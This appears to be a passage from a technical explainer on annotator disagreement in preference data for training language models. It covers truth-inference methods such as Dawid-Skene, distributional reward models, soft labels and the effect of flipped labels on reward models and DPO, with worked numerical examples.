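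3. **Check the facts.** Run code, redo calculations and look up claims. If some annotators missed a serious error, show them the evidence and let them choose again. Language models can help to find suspect labels, but people need to confirm them. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four models to check labels on whether a text was consistent with its source. Experts confirmed between 28% and 62% of the suspected errors, depending on the dataset, and over two-thirds when the models' confidence exceeded 95%.
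4. **Check the annotators' repeats.** Show them the pair again after a delay, with the responses in the opposite order, and ask whether each response is acceptable. Consider their record on other repeated pairs too, because even someone who makes mistakes 16% of the time will give the same answer twice on 73% of pairs.
5. **Ask for reasons** if the disagreement remains and the pair is important enough. Let annotators judge all the reasons anonymously, including their own.

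The developer can then decide whether to fix, drop or keep the labels:

| Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|
| The prompt or guideline was unclear, or annotators missed an error or misapplied a rule | Fix the cause and collect new labels |
| One annotator changes their answer on this pair and many others | Drop that annotator's label and replace it |
| Most annotators change their answers or find both responses equally acceptable | Keep the pair as a tie if the training method allows it, otherwise drop it |
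| Annotators give the same answers again, for reasons that fit the prompt, guideline and facts | Keep all the labels |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler rule that removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeps differences of judgement. For its role-play data, however, it accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed, so it could still discard a careful expert's unusual judgement.

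Applying every check to every contested pair would take a lot of time. The VariErr annotators spent about 20 minutes per item over the two rounds. At that speed, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with MultiPref's 39% rate of disagreement would need almost 1,300 hours of work. A developer can start with a random sample of about 200 contested pairs, since correcting one unclear guideline may resolve many other contested pairs. The sample should also include some unanimous pairs, to catch mistakes that every annotator made.

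## Estimating one label from several unreliable annotators

Some contested pairs have a correct answer, such as when one response contains a false claim or code that doesn't run. Some of the annotators are wrong about these pairs, and the developer needs to know which ones. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the annotators err independently, the first label multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two labels each divide the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or by 2.25 together. The odds for A are then 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so A has a 0.8 probability of being right even though most of the annotators chose B.

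The same reasoning gives the best weight for each vote, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote one of the stronger. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

Developers rarely know how accurate each annotator is. Truth inference statistically estimates both these accuracies and the correct labels from the annotators' labels alone, whereas peer prediction only scores the annotators.

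### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for handling errors in patient records. They describe each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible correct answer and a column for each answer the annotator might give. For example, an annotator might compare pairs of responses, A and B. If the first row is 0.8 and 0.2, the annotator chooses A on 80% of the pairs where A is correct and B on the other 20%. If the second row is 0.3 and 0.7, the annotator chooses correctly on only 70% of the pairs where B is correct. If A is always the response shown first, this matrix shows a bias towards the first position.

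Once the matrices are available, the probability that answer j is correct for an item is proportional to

π_j × (the entry in row j of each annotator's matrix for the label that annotator gave, all multiplied together)

Here π_j is the share of items whose correct answer is j. The difficulty is that estimating the matrices requires the correct answers, and estimating the correct answers requires the matrices. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm solves this by alternating between the two:

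1. Start with a provisional answer for every item, usually the majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to fill in the confusion matrices, and count how common each answer is.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Return to step 2, but count an item that is 80% likely to be A as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. Stop when the numbers barely change.

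### One round with numbers

Suppose three annotators label the same 100 pairs. In each row of the table, half the majority labels are A and half are B, so both rows of a confusion matrix have the same accuracy and one number can represent both.

| Labels | Pairs | Chance the majority is right after one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| Annotator 2 disagrees with the others | 24 | 82% | 90% |
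| Annotator 3 disagrees with the others | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| Annotator 1 disagrees with the others | 18 | 69% | 20% |

Annotator 1 matches the majority on 82 pairs, and annotators 2 and 3 match it on 76 each, so the first accuracy estimates are 82%, 76% and 76%. Where annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds for annotator 1 are 0.82/0.18 = 4.6, and the combined odds for the other two are (0.76/0.24)² = 10.0. The majority is therefore right with probability 10.0 / 14.6, or 69%.

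Step 2 then uses these probabilities in place of the majority labels. Annotator 1's expected number of correct labels is 34 × 0.98 + 48 × 0.82 + 18 × 0.31, or about 78. The figure for annotators 2 and 3 falls further, to about 70, because scoring them against a majority they had helped to form overstated their accuracy.

From the sixth round on, the algorithm rates annotator 1's label as the more likely one on the 18 disputed pairs. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at 90%, 60% and 60%, the same as in the opening example. If they are right, the majority labels are correct on about 79% of pairs and the final labels on 90%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a poor solution if its starting estimates are bad. A mirror-image solution, in which all three annotators are usually wrong, would fit these labels equally well, but starting from the majority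 vote rules it out.

### Difficulty, guessing and Bradley-Terry scores

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items with the same correct answer as equally difficult. GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, gives each item its own level of difficulty. Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, state its formula for a label being correct as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dq))

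where q is the annotator's skill and d is higher for easier items. An annotator with a skill of 1.5 is right 95% of the time if d is 2, but only 57% of the time if d is 0.2. Mistakes on hard items therefore do less damage to an annotator's estimated skill.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a model in which an annotator either knows the answer to an item or picks one by habit. It estimates how often each annotator guesses and which options they favour when they do. Someone who guesses on 40% of pairs, and always picks the first response when guessing, will be right every time the first response is better but only 60% of the time when the second is.

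Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that they report the comparison the right way round:

P(annotator chooses A) = η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A)

If the scores give A a 90% chance of winning, an annotator with an η of 0.8 chooses A 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. An annotator with an η of 0.5 chooses A half the time whatever the scores are, so their labels have no effect on the scores.

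Crowd-BT was designed to rank items that annotators compare many times. In preference data, most responses appear in only one pair, so there is little information for estimating a separate score for each. A developer could instead use the scores from a reward model, which learns from all the pairs together, and estimate each annotator's η while training it.

### How much these methods gain over majority vote

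Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five crowdsourced datasets in 2017. Four of the datasets ask annotators to choose from fixed options:

| Task | Options | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two product listings match | 2 | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Whether a tweet is positive about a company | 2 | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| How relevant a document is to a topic | 4 | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% |
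| How adult a website's content is | 4 | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% |

The gain ranges from nothing to seven percentage points and is typically three or four. No method was best on every dataset, and more complicated models were seldom worth the effort. GLAD beat majority vote on three of the four tasks, but never by more than 2.5 points. On the fifth dataset, where annotators scored emotion from −100 to 100, a plain average had smaller errors than any method that weighted annotators. Developers who weight annotators when combining graded preferences may therefore get worse results than they would from a plain average.

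The product task shows when a full confusion matrix helps. Annotators need to spot only one difference to see that two listings don't match, but have to check every detail to confirm that they do. A model with one accuracy figure per annotator can't represent this imbalance. Its F1 score for finding matches was 63.6, compared with 71.6 for Dawid-Skene and 59.1 for majority vote.

Gains can be much larger when many annotators are poor. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers sort segments of research abstracts into five categories, with 20 labels per segment. Most workers were right only 20–30% of the time. With one version of the form, after the researchers excluded labels from workers they had removed for poor work, majority vote reached 49.0% accuracy and Dawid-Skene 63.7%. One-coin Dawid-Skene, a simpler version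 with one accuracy figure per worker, reached 81.5%.

That last result is less dependable than it looks. Before the exclusions, the one-coin method scored only 51.7% on the same task, so most of its success depended on the researchers first identifying the bad annotators. With the other version of the form, one of the eight methods did worse than majority vote. Choosing the best method after seeing the correct answers also overstates what a developer would have achieved without them.

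An improvement in label accuracy does not produce an equal improvement in the trained model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on labels from simulated annotators. When each item had three to seven labels, training on Dawid-Skene labels instead of majority-vote labels raised the F1 score of one type of classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 points. For a simpler type, the differences were below one point.

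The case for majority vote is strongest when there are many good annotators. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which majority vote outperformed more complex models when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. But Zheng and colleagues' tweet dataset had 20 labels per item from annotators who averaged 79% accuracy, and Dawid-Skene still beat majority vote by 2.7 points. None of these comparisons used preference labels, and they all scored the methods against a known answer, which many preference pairs do not have.

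### When truth inference fails

If each item has only one label, annotators' accuracy can't be estimated from how often they agree, because no two of them label the same item. When Zheng and colleagues kept a single label for each product pair, one method related to Dawid-Skene classified every pair as non-matching.

Overlap is not enough if each annotator labels only a few items. In the 100-pair example, annotators 2 and 3 agree on 52 pairs, two more than expected if both were guessing. The estimate of 90% for annotator 1 depends on those two pairs, but chance would typically move the count by about five. An excess of 2 percentage points would stand out clearly from chance only with around 2,500 shared pairs.

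More answer options make the shortage of labels per annotator worse. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that a confusion matrix with K options has K(K − 1) free parameters. That comes to 30 for the six grades of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has only about 20 to 30 labels per annotator on average. To prevent overfitting, *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes using one matrix for all annotators or mixing a shared matrix with individual ones.

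Shared errors are more dangerous because the results look convincing. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the Dawid-Skene model's key assumption is that annotators' labels are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 both always choose the more confident response, which is the right choice 60% of the time. Their labels are then identical, while annotator 1, who is right 90% of the time, agrees with them on 58% of pairs. The model fits these labels perfectly if it assigns annotators 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and annotator 1 an accuracy of 58%. Collecting more pairs from the same people would only strengthen this wrong conclusion. Two annotators who copy the same language model would cause the same problem.

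Minority tastes can also look like low accuracy. Suppose five annotators compare pairs of responses, one short and one thorough. Three choose the short one 90% of the time, and two choose the thorough one 90% of the time. Starting from the majority vote, the model will treat the short response as correct and estimate the minority's accuracy at 10%. The minority's votes then get a weight of −2.20, so each of their votes for the thorough response counts as evidence for the short one, and a three-to-two split produces the same confidence as a unanimous vote.

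The damage can spread to other pairs. Suppose annotators judge half the pairs by length and half by factual errors, and the two minority annotators are 90% accurate about facts. A one-coin model will estimate their overall accuracy at about 50% and give their labels almost no weight, even on the factual pairs. Where annotators differ in taste, a developer may do better to keep the distribution of labels than to estimate one answer.

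### Estimating the care of individual users

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own question and choose one. They know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and each pair has only one label. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get around the lack of overlap by taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often:

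P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing by coin toss to 1 for full attention, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a user with an η of 0.5 chooses the stronger model 62% of the time. An EM algorithm alternates between estimating each user's η and estimating how η varies across users.

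The method needs outside information about μ, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6 or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li assume μ is the same for everyone and suggest estimating it by having experts label a few tens of comparisons.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers removed the 20% of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness, then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining labels. Filtering raised its win rate against the untrained model in all four main tests, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering left the win rate at 59%. Removing users according to their true attentiveness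 would have raised it to 67%.

A single reward model simulated every attentive user, so these results show only that the algorithm can detect random clicking when everyone else has the same taste. Real users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove them. The assumption of a common μ also fails if some users mostly ask easy questions that both models answer well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help when users ask different questions but not when they have different tastes.

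### Choosing a method

Majority vote is the right default for pairs with a correct answer. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2025) proves that no method can do better on two-option tasks if annotators are equally accurate, their error rate is the same for both options, and each option is correct on a share of items larger than that error rate. With an error rate of 20%, for example, each option has to be correct on more than 20% of items. Randomly ordering the responses ensures this.

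When annotators differ moderately in accuracy, weighting their votes by accuracy often gives the same label as a simple majority. With three labels per pair and both answers equally common, the best annotator can overrule the other two only if their odds of being right exceed the product of the others' odds. For accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, the odds are 4, 3 and 2.3. Since 3 × 2.3 is about 7, which is more than 4, the weighted vote always matches the majority.

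A weighted model is worth trying if some annotators are much better than others and the developer has enough evidence to tell them apart. About 50 test pairs with known answers are enough to distinguish an annotator who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The developer can also use test pairs to find errors that annotators share, which can't be detected by measuring how often they agree. One accuracy figure per annotator is a sensible start. A full confusion matrix is worth using only if annotators have labelled hundreds of items and mistake one label for another more often than the reverse.

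More labels are the better choice when annotators are similar, mediocre and independent. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of seven 87%. Extra labels stop helping when annotators share a misunderstanding, and the developer then needs clearer guidelines or different annotators. In Zheng and colleagues' website task, accuracy levelled off at around 36% after about five labels.

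Before adopting a weighted model, the developer should have an expert check pairs on which it disagrees with the majority vote, without showing which method chose which answer. Suppose the two methods differ on 400 of 10,000 two-option pairs, and the expert checks a random 100 of those. If the weighted model is right on 65, switching to it would correct about 260 labels and make about 140 wrong, a net gain in accuracy of 1.2 percentage points. If it is right on fewer than about 60, any advantage could easily be due to chance, and the developer should keep the majority vote.

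## Training on the spread of labels instead of the majority vote

When careful annotators differ in taste, there is no correct answer for truth inference to recover, and a majority vote almost erases the less common preference. If a tenth of annotators judge a pair the opposite way to everyone else, a panel of three sides with them only when it includes at least two of them, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. With a panel of five, it happens 0.9% of the time. If the same people are in the minority on many pairs, their views almost disappear from the whole dataset. Chua and colleagues cite earlier research showing that majority votes can under-represent demographic groups.

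The alternatives keep the minority's votes, but they need increasingly detailed records:

| Method | Records needed | Output | How a developer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several votes per pair | One score per response, with gaps that reflect the vote shares | Reward narrow winners less than clear ones |
| Mean and variance | Votes, preferably with strengths | An average score and a spread for each response | Review, drop or penalise responses that divide people |
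| Separate annotators or groups | Annotators' ID numbers or groups, with many labels each | A score for each person or group | See who would object, or adapt the model to each group |
| Simulated jury | ID numbers and annotators' characteristics | The predicted verdict of a chosen panel | Decide explicitly whose views count |

### Soft labels

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a response, which the developer uses as the training target instead of a single winner. If 70% chose A, the loss is

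loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to A. The loss is 0.69 at p = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%. It is lowest at 70%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. This is the same as averaging the losses of the separate votes, as in the earlier example of a 3-to-2 vote.

Soft labels work with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this model can only respond to a split vote by moving the two responses' scores closer together. A gap of zero could mean that the annotators don't care which response they get, or that half of them love the first one and half hate it.

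Vote shares also don't measure how much each person stands to gain. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 wealthier users and gives ten to each of 20 poorer users, it produces a net gain of 120 units but loses the vote 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so a developer who cares about average benefit has to ask people how much the difference matters to them.

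Training the language model can then remove the disagreement that the soft labels preserved. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of two responses, a score gap of 0.85 between them produces a 70/30 mix when the penalty has a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.1, the odds rise from 7/3 to (7/3)¹⁰, and the trained model gives the majority's choice more than 99.9% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, calls this concentration on a few high-scoring responses "preference collapse".

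Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, fill the gap with ten simulated votes from a language model, Llama-3 70B. They convert the votes into a margin:

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is the difference between the two responses' shares of the vote, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for 7 to 3 and 0 for an even split. The researchers subtract this margin from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the chosen response needs a larger lead on clear pairs to reach the same loss. On an evenly split pair, the loss is the ordinary one, which keeps falling as the gap widens. The method therefore pushes clear pairs further apart but, unlike a soft label, sets no limit on the gap for contested ones.

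To test it, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, it hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The gain is modest and the test is small, and results on two of the six source datasets got worse. The test also compares simulated votes with guesses about other people's votes, so it doesn't directly measure how a population divides.

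### Predicting an average and a spread

A second type of reward model predicts two numbers for each response, a mean score μ and a standard deviation s that shows how widely people's opinions of it vary. The probability that someone prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and the combined spread (the square root in the formula) is also 1, 84% of people prefer A. If the combined spread is 2, only 69% do.

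However, means 2 apart with a combined spread of 2 also give 84%. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. If this were the only ambiguity, a developer could still rank responses by how divisive they are, because the multiplication doesn't change their order. The problem is worse in practice, because most responses appear in only one pair, and many combinations of means and spreads fit a single vote share.

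Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each response, whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. With these thresholds set at −1 and +1, a response that 84% of people call acceptable and 16% call good has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the spread is 2 because opinion is far more divided.

Fang and colleagues report better results than other reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they took the threshold labels from automated scorers, which gave each response one score. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that people disagree about can receive the same score, so these labels contain no direct evidence of human disagreement. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning the scorers' judgement of quality. A developer who wants to measure disagreement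 should ask several people the two questions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to detect hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread around each response's mean. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value revealed the mixture, even though the model had no information about which question each annotator had answered.

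A second version of their model, which predicts a probability for each of several score levels, gave r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The same data can therefore produce very different r² values, so only comparisons within one version are meaningful.

The researchers then scored responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted distribution instead of the mean, which penalises any response predicted to get some very low scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The version with score levels did so 32.1% of the time when it used the mean and 13.4% when it used the bottom 1%. With the bottom 1%, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This scoring method suits safety decisions, but for creative writing it would favour bland responses that nobody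 dislikes. The researchers tested only the reward models' rankings, not the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

### Detecting contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller score gaps to response pairs on which annotators disagree. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each.

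Standard models scored the two responses in contested pairs almost as far apart as those in agreed pairs. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, scored the responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a clear winner and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences for different responses. The average gap was 0.86 points when most annotators saw a tie.

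Training a Bradley-Terry model on every vote in MultiPref made it less confident in general but did not teach it which pairs were contested. On pairs where annotators agreed, and the model should have stayed confident, the average probability it gave its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. A soft label sets the right target for each training pair, but the model still has to learn what makes a new pair divisive.

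Their own mean-and-variance model also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. These fixed cut-offs help distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree with each other. When two responses have the same mean score, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences if the spread of the difference is 0.5, but 20% ties and 45% strong preferences if the spread is 2.

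The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen one that is not strongly contested. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
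|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each helpfulness score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. The gain is probably real, but if contested pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full data, each test set has only 55 to 75 of them, and each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.08. The standard models' AUROCs just below 0.5 could therefore be due to chance. They could also reflect a real pattern, since responses have to differ noticeably to divide people, and noticeably different responses tend to get different scores.

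An AUROC of 0.648 is too low for automatic decisions. If 15% of pairs are strongly contested, and the scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, only about 28% of the pairs that the model ranks in the top 15% for divisiveness would be strongly contested. That is nearly twice the rate in a random sample, so the model could help a developer decide which pairs should get more votes.

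Zhang and colleagues used it in a similar way on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. They examined the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the automated judge preferred the complying response every time. If a developer's policy was to refuse such requests, its model would score lower for following that policy.

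### Predicting each annotator's label

A predicted spread of labels shows that people disagree but not who they are. A developer can find out by training a separate output for each annotator or group. The simplest method described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* groups annotators by demographics or by patterns in their labels, then fits one reward model to each group.

Modelling individuals requires more data per person, but some methods reduce this requirement by sharing information between annotators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's labels and describes each annotator as a weighted mixture of them, so the developer has to estimate only a few weights per person. For example, an annotator might have a weight of 0.8 on a function that favours short answers and 0.2 on one that favours thorough answers. Such methods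 still require a record of which labels came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that variational preference learning, another method of this kind, requires annotators' ID numbers during training, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' method does not.

The best recent comparison comes from a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Fifteen teams worked on four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. One task was to predict each item's label distribution, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The three leading systems on the first task predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them, so modelling individuals can help even if a developer wants only the distribution.

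However, predicting individual annotators' labels was often difficult. A baseline that always gave the most common label came fifth overall, ahead of several teams. On the irony data, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators (506) made this task hard. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had 872 annotators, and there the winner reduced the average error from 0.239 to 0.156 of the scale's full range.

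The largest gains were on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people labelled all 500 items. On inference, the error fell from 0.345 to 0.124. The leading systems also used these annotators' written explanations, which can come close to stating the label. The result may therefore not carry over to datasets without explanations.

The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographics hardly helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found much the same for toxicity. None of the datasets contained preference pairs. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict a new user's labels.

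### A jury of simulated annotators

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a distribution is not enough for someone who has to make a decision. If 40% of annotators find a comment toxic, a moderator still needs to know whether they are the people the comment attacks. Their system lets the moderator choose a panel:

1. The developer trains a model to predict each annotator's label from the text, the annotator's identity and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
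2. The moderator specifies a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws annotators who fit the description and predicts how each would label the new comment.
4. It repeats the draw many times, then reports the median verdict and the share of juries that reached each decision.

It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much depends on the moderator's choice.

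The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments with five labels each. Its predictions of individual toxicity ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating from every annotator of a comment. When 18 moderators designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications, though this doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

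The dataset had about 31 labels per annotator, not many more than HelpSteer3-Preference has, so the method may be feasible for preference data. But people's taste in long responses may be harder to predict than their reaction to a short comment. The jurors' votes are also only predictions. If the model misjudges how a whole group would react, drawing more juries repeats the mistake, and the group's members can't object. For important decisions, a developer should ask some real members of the group and compare their answers with the simulated ones.

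### Whether disagreement is worth preserving

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself"). A preference dataset is meant to record what people value, and people value different things. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice is therefore a false record, even if a model trained on it scores well. This argument does not depend on accuracy, so it is not refuted if training on the spread of labels improves accuracy only modestly.

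Keeping the individual labels also has a practical advantage, since a developer can calculate the majority from them at any time but cannot recover discarded labels from the majority. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because its creators had kept the individual annotations.

One objection to training on the spread is that a deployed model still has to choose one response. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision, and compare them to a court that issues one ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions. A chatbot that reproduces the spread can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's preferred response. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer, the rest want a long one, and the model cannot tell which users want which. Always giving a short answer satisfies 70% of users, while giving short answers 70% of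 the time and long ones 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes two other ways to use the spread besides matching the population's proportions. The model can present a range of reasonable answers, or it can adjust to a particular perspective on request. A chatbot could give the short answer and offer more detail, which would suit most people in both groups. When the options exclude each other, as with complying or refusing, this is harder, and the developer has to set a policy.

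Another objection is that a few votes estimate a distribution poorly. If three of five annotators choose A, the 95% confidence interval for A's support in the whole pool runs from 23% to 88%, so a large majority of the pool could favor either response. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take more than 90 annotators.

This is a strong objection to treating the split on one pair as a fact about the population. It also makes distributional models hard to test. If the true share is 70%, a model that predicts exactly 70% will still differ from a five-person vote by 17 points on average. The objection to training on the votes is weaker, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and the errors in their vote shares tend to cancel out. The errors in majority labels don't cancel out in this way, because they always exaggerate the more popular side.

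The third objection is that some of the spread comes from annotators' mistakes, and a soft label counts a mistaken vote the same as a sincere one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that error is still hard to separate from real variation. A developer who has estimated the rate of mistakes from repeated pairs can allow for it across a large group of similar pairs, but five votes are too few to correct the split on a single pair.

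The answer format may also affect the spread of labels. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF twice, once by rating each response and once by choosing between them. Disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement on it in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But only two people judged each item, so chance would have kept the correlation low even if the same items were contested in both formats.

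These objections are good reasons not to treat every split as a difference in values, but none of them justifies deleting the individual votes. A developer can decide separately whether to train on those votes by comparing a reward model trained on them with one trained on majority labels. Among new pairs where a model gives one response a probability of about 70%, that response should get about 70% of the votes. A model could pass this test by giving nearly the same probability to every pair, so the developer should also collect 50 or more votes on a small set of pairs and check whether the model's probabilities are closer to 50% on the contested pairs than on the rest.

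## What wrong labels do to reward models and preference optimization

Whatever checks a developer uses, some recorded preferences will be the reverse of what the annotator intended. The damage depends on how many there are and whether the errors are random. Random errors mostly make a reward model less confident, while errors that favour one kind of response can teach it the wrong preference.

### Random flips

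Let P be the probability that an annotator who makes no mistakes prefers A to B. The flip rate ε is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the intended one. A label for A is either an intended A recorded correctly or an intended B recorded wrongly, so

P(label is A) = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

With a flip rate of 20%, a true 90% appears as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives A a lead of 1.05 instead of 2.2. The order survives, because A still gets more than half the labels whenever P is above 50% and ε is below 50%:

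| True preference for A | True score gap | Share of labels and gap, ε = 20% | Share of labels and gap, ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56%, 0.24 | 52%, 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74%, 1.05 | 58%, 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79%, 1.35 | 60%, 0.40 |

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, even the best response is preferred in at most 80% of labels on average, so a clear winner and an overwhelming one end up with similar scores.

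Flipped labels also slow learning. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives error bounds for a simplified language model. The bounds imply that when a fraction ε of labels is flipped, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same quality as with no flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

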